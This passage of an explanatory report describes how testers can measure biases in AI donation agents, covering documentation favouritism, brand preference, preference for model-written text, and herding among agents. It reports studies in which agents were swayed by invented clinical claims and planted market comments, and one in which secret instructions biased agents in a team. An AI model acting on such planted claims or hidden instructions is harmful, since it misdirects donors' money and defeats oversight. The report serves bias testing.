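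The tester then repeats the test in other formats, asking the agent to rate the same appeals one at a time, rank them with ties allowed, and divide money among them in both a transparent and a disguised version. Each version needs a placebo feature, such as the fundraiser's hobby, and a planted effect. The tester can plant an effect by adding 30 dollars to every documented appeal in a copy of the results, then check that the analysis finds it. In a separate session, the tester can ask the agent an open-ended question about what the task was for.

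Ratings, ranks and dollars need a common scale. The usual one is

d = (average with the feature − average without it) / standard deviation

Suppose an extra report raises an appeal's rating by 0.2 points, where ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, and raises its payment by 6 dollars, where payments have a standard deviation of 60. Then d is 0.25 for rating and 0.10 for dividing. If an agent always splits the money equally, the standard deviation of its payments is zero and d can't be calculated. When *FairFund-Bench* compares the two versions, it handles this by using the standard deviation from the disguised test for both.

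With 400 runs of each version, the 95% intervals are about 0.11 to 0.39 for rating and −0.04 to 0.24 for dividing. The difference between the two effects is 0.15, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.35, so the data don't show that the bias differs between formats, even though only the rating interval excludes zero. To compare formats, the tester has to estimate that difference directly, as Vohra and Ravikiran did for their main test.

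If the formats disagree, the report to the donor should give each result separately, with its interval, starting with the format the agent will use. An average could hide two opposite biases, and so can a single consistency score. For its score, *FairFund-Bench* takes the range of d across the three tasks, averages it over all the features and subtracts the result from 1. A feature with an effect of 0.10 in rating, −0.05 in ranking and zero in dividing would contribute a fairly high 0.85, even though the effect reversed direction between rating and ranking.

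The tester also has to repeat the work when the agent's model changes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 models on hiring decisions and found that the only one from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.1 percentage points, while later generations were biased in the opposite direction. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models in Lukk's study, Vohra and Ravikiran's follow-up and both rounds of the trust study all have successors now. Lukk also tested Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large, whose weights are public, so a tester can still run the original appeals on those exact models to check a new set-up before using it on the donor's agent.

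## Whether favouring well-documented options is a bias

An agent that favours documented appeals in every format a tester tries may still serve its donor well, because documents provide information. Suppose two village groups both report that 100 dollars buys 14 food parcels, but an outside auditor has checked only one group's delivery records. The agent has more reason to believe the audited group.

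But good reports take staff time, digital skill and fluency in a language that funders read, and a group can feed people well with little of any of these. An agent that rewards documents may therefore fund whoever reports best. Novikau, the founder of zooidfund, calls this advantage "machine-legibility privilege". Novikau argues that AI could lead donors to small groups outside their existing networks, because it makes unfamiliar organisations much cheaper to assess. But AI can't supply information that isn't visible anywhere. As it does more of the assessing, the advantage that some groups now get from good contacts may pass to others simply because machines can easily identify and compare them.

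Novikau sees a parallel in aid localisation, the effort to give local organisations more of the money and control in humanitarian work. Programmes meant to strengthen these organisations can teach them to satisfy donors' requirements rather than to deliver aid. In the worst case, the organisations become easier to fund and less effective. Novikau calls this failure well established but gives no figures.

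AI assistants can miss information about some organisations for purely technical reasons. According to Fundraise Up's *Agentic Giving*, they usually can't read online donation forms because the contents load in the visitor's browser, so the assistant receives the page without the campaign's name, description or suggested amounts. Fundraise Up has an interest in stressing this problem because it offers a remedy, but a charity could plausibly lose gifts because of its choice of web software.

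### An older idea: ease of evaluation

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people. For *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Hsee asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered 33,200 dollars to the experienced one and 31,200 dollars to the one with high grades (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*). Students who saw only one candidate offered 26,800 dollars to the experienced one and 32,700 dollars to the one with high grades. Hsee's explanation is that these students knew what a 4.9 average meant but couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot without something to compare it with.

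Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) found the same reversal in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, which asked 94 Americans to make hypothetical donations. One charity spent 600 of every 1,000 dollars on administration and saved five lives with the rest. The other spent less on administration but saved fewer than half as many lives. People who saw only one charity offered an average of 254 dollars to the one that spent less on administration and 156 to the one that saved more lives. People who saw both offered an average of 102 and 310 dollars respectively. Spiteri (2022) repeated the comparison in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?* and also found that people who saw both charities based their donations on cost-effectiveness.

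AI agents also rely on figures that are easy to evaluate. Cherep and colleagues note that the agents in their shopping tests treated customer ratings as nearly decisive, although ratings are often a poor measure of objective quality.

Difficulty of evaluation is a different problem from uncertainty. The students knew the exact number of programs but didn't know how to judge it. A village group's claim of 14 parcels is easy to understand but may be wrong. Showing appeals side by side, or telling the agent what a parcel usually costs, helps it interpret a figure but doesn't make the figure more reliable. If an agent stops favouring low overheads once it knows the usual cost of a parcel, the tester can attribute the preference to ease of evaluation.

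### How much weight a document deserves

To work out how far an agent should trust thin evidence, treat each appeal's reported result as a signal of its true result. Suppose similar appeals deliver 10 parcels per 100 dollars on average (the prior mean), and their true results vary around that average with a variance of 16 (the prior variance). The signal equals the true result plus an error that averages zero. The variance of this error is the noise variance, which here describes the evidence and not the variation between an agent's runs. The agent combines the signal with what it knew beforehand:

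estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × prior mean

If the error is unrelated to the true result, the expected squared error of the estimate is

w² × noise variance + (1 − w)² × prior variance

A high w lets in more of the noise, while a low w ignores real differences between appeals. The sum is smallest when w × noise variance equals (1 − w) × prior variance, which gives

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

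If the noise variance is 4 for a documented appeal and 16 for a sparse one, then w is 16/20 = 0.8 for the documented appeal and 16/32 = 0.5 for the sparse one.

| | Weight on the signal | Estimate if the signal is 14 | Estimate if the signal is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented appeal | 0.8 | 13.2 | 6.8 |
| Sparse appeal | 0.5 | 12 | 8 |

A sound agent funds the well-documented appeal if both appeals report 14 parcels per 100 dollars, and the sparsely documented one if both report 6. Good documentation makes a poor result more certain, while thin evidence leaves more chance that the group does better than it reports. In this example, the choice switches at 10, the prior mean. An agent that always picks the well-documented appeal is biased, and its choice delivers an average of 1.2 fewer parcels per 100 dollars when both appeals report 6.

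If true results and errors both follow bell curves, a sound agent picks the documented appeal in half of all random pairs. It gets about 11.8 parcels per 100 dollars, while an agent that always picks the documented appeal gets 10. The sound agent picks documented appeals more often when it chooses one winner from a longer list. Among five documented and five sparse appeals, a documented one has the highest estimate about 61% of the time, because estimates based on good evidence spread further from the average. So a donor can't conclude that an agent is biased just because most of its favourites are well documented.

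### Risk, silence and the cost of checking

The formula suits a donor who cares only about the expected number of parcels. A cautious donor also minds the uncertainty that remains after the agent's estimate. This remaining variance is (1 − w) × prior variance, or 3.2 for the documented appeal and 8 for the sparse one. If the donor deducts k parcels for each unit of remaining variance, the switch point drops from 10 to 10 − 16k. With k = 0.25, the agent should favour the documented appeal whenever both appeals report the same result and that result is above 6.

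The tester should therefore ask about risk before the first run. A foundation that would face a scandal over one failed grant has good reason to be cautious. A donor who spreads small gifts over many appeals has less reason to be, since good and bad surprises partly cancel out.

Missing documents can be evidence too. If every group could easily publish its delivery records, groups with good records would do so, and an agent could reasonably suspect the rest. Suppose groups that publish nothing deliver 7 parcels on average instead of 10. When both appeals report 6, the estimate for the sparsely documented one falls from 8 to 6.5, just below the 6.8 for the well-documented one. But if a group publishes nothing because it has nobody to write reports, the missing records reveal little about its work, and an agent that marks it down is penalising it for being short of staff. A tester can give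 the reason for the missing records in some runs and see whether the agent takes it into account.

The agent may also be able to check the sparse appeal's true result before giving. When both appeals report 14, there is about a one in three chance that this result is above 13.2, the estimate for the documented appeal. Knowing it would raise the expected outcome by about 0.63 parcels per 100 dollars, so the check is worth buying if it costs less than about 4.5% of the gift. On a gift of 100 dollars that is 4.50 dollars, far more than the one cent zooidfund charges to open an appeal's evidence and far less than the cost of a trip to the village. On a grant of 50,000 dollars it is roughly 2,270 dollars, which might pay for a visit, so a large donor can be careless to rely on documents even where a small donor would be right to.

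A donor who gives every month can also learn by making a trial gift and seeing the result. Agents may be bad at this. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times in a row which of two other agents should do a task. They typically settled on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

### Familiar names and impressive numbers

A familiar name can work much like a document, because the model's training data included text about the organisation. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested three models on sets of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands, with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. Even a result this uniform can follow from the weighting formula, since a sound agent facing ten equally promising products may pick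 the one it has most information about every time. The preference was also weak. In head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher to win half the time.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger preference in *Source Preference in the Wild*. Their 12 agents searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers paired results from different websites where one result met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other, and rotated the lists so that position favoured neither. They then counted how often an agent chose the worse result over the better one.

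| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Agent took the worse one (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Site the model prefers | Site the model avoids | 68% |
| Neutral site | Neutral site | 19% |
| Site the model avoids | Site the model prefers | 2% |

The researchers swapped the sources shown on pairs of results that met the same requirements, to isolate the effect of the name. In shopping, agents chose the same content 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it appeared under a preferred site's name.

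Part of this preference could be sensible guesswork. When a product's text gave no price, some agents reasoned that a site they preferred usually charges little. Song and colleagues tested this by adding the same suitable price to both products. The preferred site's product had won 69 to 96% of the time, depending on the model, and won 59 to 94% with the prices added. The missing price therefore explains some of the preference. The preferred site's lead over an even 50% shrank by more than half for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3 8B, and by less than half for the other three.

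Telling the agents that the website had no bearing on price made almost no difference, but telling them that the less favoured retailer was usually cheap cut the preferred site's wins by 7 to 23 points. A donor who only tells an agent to "ignore how well known a charity is" may therefore change its choices very little.

Training can create such a preference where none existed. Song and colleagues invented pairs of rival shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models to choose the better of two products, one from each shop. In training, one shop in each pair sold the better product in 80% of cases. The models then chose that shop's products 70 to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. When the researchers trained models with each shop selling the better product equally often, no preference appeared. A shop's good record justifies some preference for it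 when information is missing, but not when both products meet the request equally well.

Agents don't always favour the biggest name. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that models asked to name a brand mostly give the market leader, but often pick another when they have to recommend several and then choose one. In 26 of 42 categories, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand. For example, Brooks replaced Nike and Signal replaced WhatsApp, though both are still well known and widely written about online. A famous name can also be a proxy for a real feature of an option. In *PriceBench* (2026), 11 of 23 models preferred all five hotel chains to an otherwise identical independent hotel, but only 7 did once the analysis accounted for the neighbourhood.

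Unchecked numbers can sway an agent. Chu and Hou added invented clinical evidence to an unknown brand's description, such as a trial with 120 participants and a significant result. The brand's win rate against the real one rose from about 4% to 73%, the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 55%. When the researchers made the claims more aggressive, Claude Sonnet chose it only 9% of the time. When all nine invented brands made such claims, the real brand again won 94% of the time. Under the formula, an agent should give a number more weight only if the number is likely to be accurate, and the agent has little reason to think that about results from a trial nobody can look up.

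### AI-written research proposals

Polish is the part of documentation least related to the work itself, and AI has made it easy to produce. *Scientific Text Analysis with Robots applied to observatory proposals* (2024) found signs that ChatGPT slightly favoured telescope proposals it had edited, while human reviewers saw no improvement.

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. For each of eight research projects, a human researcher and three AI assistants wrote separate one-page plans from the same title, background and goal. ChatGPT corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans, so that mistakes would not reveal which plans were human. Four scientists and two AI models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

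| Reviewer | AI-written plans | Human-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four scientists | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |

The AI reviewers' scoring gap was about 1.2 points for clarity and for the planning of tools and resources, but only 0.6 to 0.75 points for choice of methods and feasibility. Both AI reviewers also identified whether a human or an AI wrote each plan. In a further test, a model scored the plans before judging who wrote them, and the gap remained.

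The AI reviewers disagreed with the scientists, but the comparison doesn't settle who was right. The scoring guide rewarded logical phases and precise lists of tools, which AI assistants readily produce, so the AI reviewers may have followed the guide more literally. The scientists' scores were also an uncertain standard, because the four scientists, who also wrote the paper, often disagreed with each other. Each AI wrote its own plan, so content and style varied together. To show that style alone raised the scores, someone would have to compare scores for the same plan written in both styles.

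*Beyond Better Ideas* by Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) reports a similar finding, but its data don't establish that GPT-4.1 treated AI help differently than human reviewers did. In the study, 35 student teams wrote 70 proposals, some with AI help. GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.18 points higher for overall quality, a significant difference, while human reviewers scored them 0.04 points higher, which was not significant. The difference between those two gaps is 0.14 points, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.39, which includes zero. Teams with and without AI help also worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases.

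The best evidence on style comes from experiments by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, paper or film. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed these results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* to test whether models favour their own writing in particular, and found an extra preference for it of 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues likewise found no sign that AI reviewers favoured their own maker's model. If agents share this general preference for model-written text, a donor can't avoid it by switching to another company's agent, and a charity that has any good chatbot rewrite its appeal may be chosen more often by all of them.

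### Tests that vary the evidence

The amount, format, polish and relevance of a charity's documentation usually improve together as the charity grows, so a tester has to vary them separately. Each version of an appeal should report the same result, such as 14 parcels per 100 dollars.

The tester varies the amount of documentation by adding pages that contain nothing new. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a similar step, in which researchers added irrelevant records to an agent's evidence. The tester should try this with appeals shown to the agent alone and side by side. Weaver and Garcia found in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* that people average what they read about a single option, so a mildly good item can lower their opinion of a very good option, but add the items up when they compare options. AI scores can also depend on how much text the model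 is given. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, found systematic differences between two models' scores for full articles and their scores for titles and abstracts alone.

To test the effect of format, the tester presents the same delivery records as a table, a paragraph and a photograph of a handwritten ledger. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Before Agents Decide* that evidence may be present in a form that hides what matters. An agent that does worse with the ledger may have misread it, so the tester should then ask the agent, in a separate session, what the ledger recorded.

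The test for polish compares a plain appeal with two rewrites, one by a chatbot and one by a professional editor. A person checks that neither rewrite changes any facts. If both rewrites attract more money than the original, the agent favours fluent writing. If only the chatbot's version does, the agent favours machine style.

Relevance is the only feature of the documentation that should affect the agent's allocation. To test this, the tester attaches either delivery records for the project or equally long and polished accounts of the head office's rent. An agent that favours a project when it has more pages, but treats these two attachments the same, is rewarding the amount of documentation.

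With two levels of each feature, there are 16 versions of an appeal. The tester then runs each version with a good reported result and with a poor one, which makes 32 versions, or 800 runs at 25 runs each. The poor results are essential, because real appeals rarely report them and a biased agent may behave exactly like a sound one without them. These invented figures show how often two agents fund the documented appeal over a sparse one:

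| | Both report 14 parcels | Both report 6 parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that weighs the evidence | 85% | 20% |
| Agent that rewards paperwork | 85% | 80% |

The tester should tell both agents that similar appeals deliver 10 parcels on average, and how inaccurate each kind of report has been in the past. Otherwise an agent might keep choosing the documented appeal at 6 parcels because it assumes that most appeals deliver fewer.

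The agent may not read every appeal, so the tester also needs a log of which appeals it opened, which files it requested and in what order. In half the runs, the tester can put the full text of every appeal in the prompt. If the preference for well-documented appeals disappears in those runs, it probably came from what the agent chose to open.

A design from *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) can then show whether an agent fails to look for evidence or fails to use it. The benchmark removes certain facts from what an agent normally sees and restores them only if the agent makes a valid request. Each task has two versions, and only the missing facts show whether the agent should act. In a donation test, the delivery records of the group with the sparse appeal would be available on request, and they would be excellent in half the runs and terrible in the other half. An agent that never requests the records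 may need only an instruction to check before it pays. That instruction won't help an agent that requests them and still rejects the group when the records are excellent.

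## When following other donors or agents is a bias

An agent that can't get a village group's delivery records can still see how many people have given to the group. That number can be much stronger evidence about the group if the donors judged for themselves than if they followed each other.

Suppose an agent is choosing between appeals A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Everyone who looks into them gets a private signal, evidence that nobody else sees, which points to the better appeal 70% of the time. Two earlier donors chose A, but the agent's own signal favours B.

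If each donor followed their own signal, the agent has two signals for A and its own signal for B. Each signal multiplies the odds by 7/3 (0.7/0.3) in the direction it favors. One signal for A cancels the signal for B, which leaves odds of 7 to 3, or a probability of 0.70, that A is the better appeal. The agent should therefore fund A, even though its own signal favors B. If the second donor copied the first, the second choice adds no evidence, so the agent has one signal each way and the probability is 0.50. An agent that follows the two donors just as readily in both cases is herding.

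The agent often won't know whether the second donor copied or chose independently. If there is a 50% chance that the second donor copied, that donor would choose A 85% of the time when A is better and 65% of the time when B is better. The odds that A is better are then 0.85 to 0.65, a probability of 0.57, which is closer to the result for a donor who copied than for one who chose independently.

At even odds, funding A instead of B does the donor no harm on average. A tester can make the mistake harmful by giving the agent a private signal that favors B and is right 75% of the time. A is then the better choice with probability 0.64 if the donors chose independently and 0.44 if the second copied the first, so a sound agent funds A in the first case and B in the second.

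A donor count can also matter for reasons unrelated to quality. An appeal that has nearly reached its target has less use for another 100 dollars, while a well that is only half funded may provide no water. The tester should therefore state the same remaining need in every version.

### How two gifts can decide the next 900

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) analyses people who decide in turn after seeing what others chose. Each person has good reason to consider earlier choices, because they may reflect useful information. Yet people end up copying others instead of using what they know, and the group does worse as a result. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this pattern an informational cascade, which occurs when it is best to follow the people ahead regardless of one's own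 information.

The same 70% signals can produce a cascade. The first donor follows their signal. A second donor whose signal disagrees faces even odds, and we assume they follow their own signal too. If both choose A, the third donor should choose A even with a signal for B, as in the example above. The fourth donor can work out that the third would have chosen A whatever their signal, so the third gift adds no information and the fourth donor is in the same position. Nine hundred gifts to A can therefore provide only as much evidence as two. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) models rational agents as counting choices only up to the point where the cascade began.

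The first two donors both pick the better appeal 49% of the time and the worse one 9% of the time. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts over. A cascade therefore settles on the worse appeal in about 16% of cases (0.09/0.58), however many donors follow. If 900 donors had each acted on their own signal, the majority would almost certainly have picked the better appeal.

Cascades also break easily. If an inspector who is right 70% of the time publishes a report favouring B, a donor whose own signal favours B now has two signals for each option and no longer needs to follow the crowd. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why mass behaviour can change abruptly. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give the sudden popularity of oat bran and red wine as examples.

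Agents on zooidfund publish their gifts and their reasons for giving, which ClawHub calls "peer signal". The reasons can provide more evidence than the gift. A new agent that can't yet open evidence files has grounds to follow one that has read them, but it has no grounds to count three more agents as further evidence if they only repeat what the first one wrote.

### Imitation, shared information and shared errors

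Suppose 20 donors' agents all give most of their money to the fourth appeal in a list. They may have imitated each other, or they may have read the same accurate report of a flood. They may also all run on one model that favours whatever comes fourth, and so make the same error without seeing each other's choices.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models trade alike even when they can't copy each other. Seven models each responded to 64 invented trading scenarios without seeing the others' answers. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that was explained by the gap between price and true value, then correlated the remainder across all 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher in pairs of more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

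Such correlation limits what a crowd of agents can add. If each agent's remaining behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the average of N agents has

variance = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues put the variance of a single model at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, so ρ is about one half and even a thousand agents are equivalent to only about two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a more extreme result, in which ten forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.68 for that result.

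Not all of this correlation is error. The scenarios also varied price trends and analysts' views, and any sensible response to these that all the models shared would count towards the correlation. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence about capability than 21 independent pairs would be.

The same researchers tested the effect of shared information in a simulated market, where every agent received eight comments per round. With mixed comments, every order moved the price towards the true value. When all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With no other traders in the market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The agents made the same mistake without needing to copy each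 other, though they may partly have been following instructions, because the comments told them to trade on the lower value. One false news story about a charity could have the same effect on donors' agents.

### A design that separates the causes

The tester starts with the same ten appeals and hides the donor counts in half the runs. In the other half, the tester picks an appeal at random and shows donor counts in which most donors chose it. The remaining changes are to the evidence and the models. The table shows the result each cause would produce on its own.

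| Change | Imitation | Shared information | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide earlier choices | Allocations become less alike | No change | No change |
| Show a majority for a random appeal | Money moves to that appeal | No change | No change |
| Give each agent different evidence | Little change | Allocations become less alike | Little change |
| Mix models | Little change | Little change | Allocations become less alike |

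Testers should vary both the number of earlier donors an agent sees and the fraction who agree. Comparing three of four donors with 300 of 400, for example, changes the number but not the fraction. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Predictions that used only the fraction got the spread of posts wrong, but measurements of how a single agent responded to both the fraction and the number of accounts predicted the cascades in full simulations. Testers can therefore learn a lot from one agent before paying to run hundreds.

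The tester also has to say where the choices came from. In one version, each donor studied the appeals without seeing anyone else's gift. In another, most donors gave after seeing the total. In a useful third version, the tester states that a computer drew the donor count at random. Such a count contains no evidence about the appeal, so an agent that still gives more money to appeals with high counts is biased under almost any aim the donor could have.

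Mixing models is the weakest of these changes, because Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies also behave alike. If the allocations stay similar in a mixed group that sees no earlier choices, the tester still can't tell good shared judgement from a shared mistake. Pairs with a known right answer help to tell them apart. For example, if two identical appeals are on platforms with different fees, agents that all pick the one with the higher fee are making the same mistake.

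### Measuring herding

The first measure is the rate of switching towards the majority. The tester runs each decision with earlier choices hidden, keeps the runs in which the agent did not choose the majority's appeal, and repeats them with the majority visible:

switching rate = runs that move to the majority's appeal / runs that started elsewhere

If the agent moves toward the majority in 24 of 60 such runs, the rate is 40%. Some of those moves would have happened anyway because of noise, so the tester also repeats the 60 runs with the choices still hidden. If the agent moves in nine of them, or 15%, the majority accounts for about 25 percentage points of the original rate. A sound agent can have a high rate when donors chose independently. A rate that barely drops when the agent learns that the donors copied one another is evidence of herding.

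The second measure shows how concentrated the money is. It is the sum of the squared funding shares:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Concentration is 0.1 when ten appeals receive equal amounts, 0.5 when two appeals each receive half the money, and 1 when a single appeal receives everything. To measure herding, the tester should first pool all the agents' money. If ten agents each give everything to one appeal, every agent has a concentration of 1, but the pooled figure is 0.1 if they choose ten different appeals and 1 if they all choose the same one. In small groups, chance alone can raise the pooled figure. If twenty agents each pick one of ten appeals at random, it averages 0.145 rather than 0.1.

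High concentration isn't a fault in itself. In the food parcel example, giving half the money to each of the two cheapest appeals was the best allocation, and its concentration was 0.5. So the tester compares the pooled concentration when agents can see each other's choices with the figure when they can't. Running several separate groups from the same start also helps. If a different appeal gets the most money in each group, chance early choices are probably deciding the outcome.

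### Agents that know how accurate the others are

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) used signals with stated accuracy, much like those in the example. Nine models each received one piece of private evidence and the decisions of one to three advisers, then chose between two diagnoses, two legal verdicts or two kinds of investment. In the investment task, every signal was right 70% of the time. When the more likely option had a probability of 0.70, the models picked it in 85% of cases.

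The study also estimated the weight models gave to each source, where 1 is the weight a perfect reasoner would give.

| Task | Accuracy of each signal | Weight on own evidence | Weight on advisers | Sided with own evidence at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The models relied too heavily on others only when everyone's evidence was poor. Even then, a weight of 1.55 means treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as if they were right about 58% of the time. This error is small for one adviser but grows as advisers are added. The study changed the story along with the accuracy, so something about legal cases could also explain the extra weight. The models gave human and AI advisers almost equal weight. The stated accuracy always described an adviser judging without outside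 information, so the study did not test whether the models discount advisers who copied others.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), by two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, found that AI models followed other traders too little. It repeated a trading experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with financial professionals. Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saw the current price, the earlier trades and a signal that was right 70% of the time. In one version, the price already reflected everything the earlier trades revealed, so traders had no reason to follow them. The professionals still herded in 4.9% of decisions, while the models never did.

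In a second version, prices reacted too slowly to earlier trades, and following the majority could be profitable. The models had such an opportunity in 37% of decisions and never took it. In one case, four of the five earlier trades were purchases and the price was 62. Claude worked out from its own signal that the asset was worth 30 and sold, but the asset was worth 83 once the earlier trades were counted. When Hansen and Lee changed the prompt to guide the models towards maximising profit, the models herded profitably in 47% of decisions, and the average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95.

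So a low switching rate doesn't prove that an agent is serving its donor well. In the opening example, an agent that ignored two independent donors would choose the better appeal only 30% of the time.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, contrasts this result with Fin-Bias, a study in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts. The results may differ because a rating states a conclusion, whereas an agent has to infer what a list of trades implies. A charity's star rating might therefore sway a donation agent more than its donor count does. A tester could check this by showing the agent each one separately.

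### Popularity among 168,480 song recommenders

In most crowds, unlike among advisers with a stated accuracy, earlier choices influence later ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Each AI agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts. Eight separate groups of 720 saw how many times their own group had recommended each song, and eight more saw these counts with the titles in order of popularity.

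The researchers measured how far the counts pulled recommendations away from those of the first group:

divergence = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all songs

Here p is a song's share of recommendations with counts visible and q its share without them. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only counts and four times when the list was also sorted by popularity. With sorted lists, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Models that reason before answering generally herded less.

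Early chance choices had lasting effects. For all 13 models, when the lists were ordered, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. Human groups tended to recover. In 15 of 16, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier downloads had. In the AI groups with ordered lists, the average improvement in this match was close to zero.

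The comparison with humans is loose, because people listened to different songs and could sample as many as they liked. Following the counts was also partly sensible. An agent choosing from titles alone could learn something from agents that had read the lyrics. Once it had read them itself, it could learn much less from the counts, since the earlier agents were the same model with different personal profiles. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, the herding weakened but did not disappear. A donation test could therefore hide donor counts at the shortlist stage in some runs and at the final decision in others, to see which stage produces the herding.

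### Herding with real money

The largest live record comes from DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day contest in which 3,505 people gave AI agents real cryptocurrency to trade. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the agents ran on one Qwen model and could not talk to each other. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token, FEET, within one hour. Each purchase raised the trading volume and price momentum that later agents saw.

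All three causes could have contributed, because the agents could respond to each other's trades, read the same market data, and shared a model and a prompt template. Barton and colleagues say that they can't isolate a single cause. Even with a shared model, the agents often traded in opposite directions, because their owners had given them different instructions and they held different tokens. About 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it.

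The contest also produced 3,878 "sell cascades", loosely defined as ten agents selling one token within ten minutes. With roughly 300,000 trades in 12 tokens over 21 days, the average token had about eight trades every ten minutes, so busy periods alone would produce some cascades. The follow-up, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports that the average overlap between two agents' holdings rose from 0.304 to 0.473, where 1 means identical sets of tokens. This rise isn't clear evidence of imitation, because the contest periodically eliminated the weakest token, and a shorter list tends to raise the overlap by itself.

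A later group of agents, trading mostly with simulated money, gave clearer evidence. Their prompt listed the three assets that had gained most, the three that had lost most, and the three most traded. The agents chose the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed, although the two were in similar market positions. A giving site that shows agents its three most popular appeals could likewise concentrate donations just by listing them, even if popularity itself has no effect on the agents' choices. To check for this, the tester can fill the three places at random and remove the word "popular".

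*AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that none of the studies it reviewed had applied the standard market measures of herding to live trading by AI agents. One such measure compares the share of traders buying an asset with the average share across all assets, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. Testers could use a donation platform's records to make the same calculation for appeals.

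### When several biased agents decide together

Some donors may split the work among agents, with one summarising appeals, another scoring them and a third deciding. The later agents can catch mistakes only if they judge for themselves. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports over 99.9% agreement between large models in such a chain, with less than 0.1% of errors corrected. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Its test for a cascade is whether earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence does. But identical models that read the same file would often agree even if none saw another's answer, so the test also needs runs with the earlier positions hidden.

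A team can also be more biased than its members. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment in which agents predicted which of 395 students would fail mathematics. In some runs, secret instructions told one or more agents to favour female students in borderline cases. The researchers measured the resulting bias in a team where one agent explained patterns in the data, a second made predictions and a third acted as judge. They added the fall in the predicted failure rate for women to the rise for men, both relative to runs without the instruction.

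| Model | Sum of effects with one biased agent at a time | Effect with all three biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
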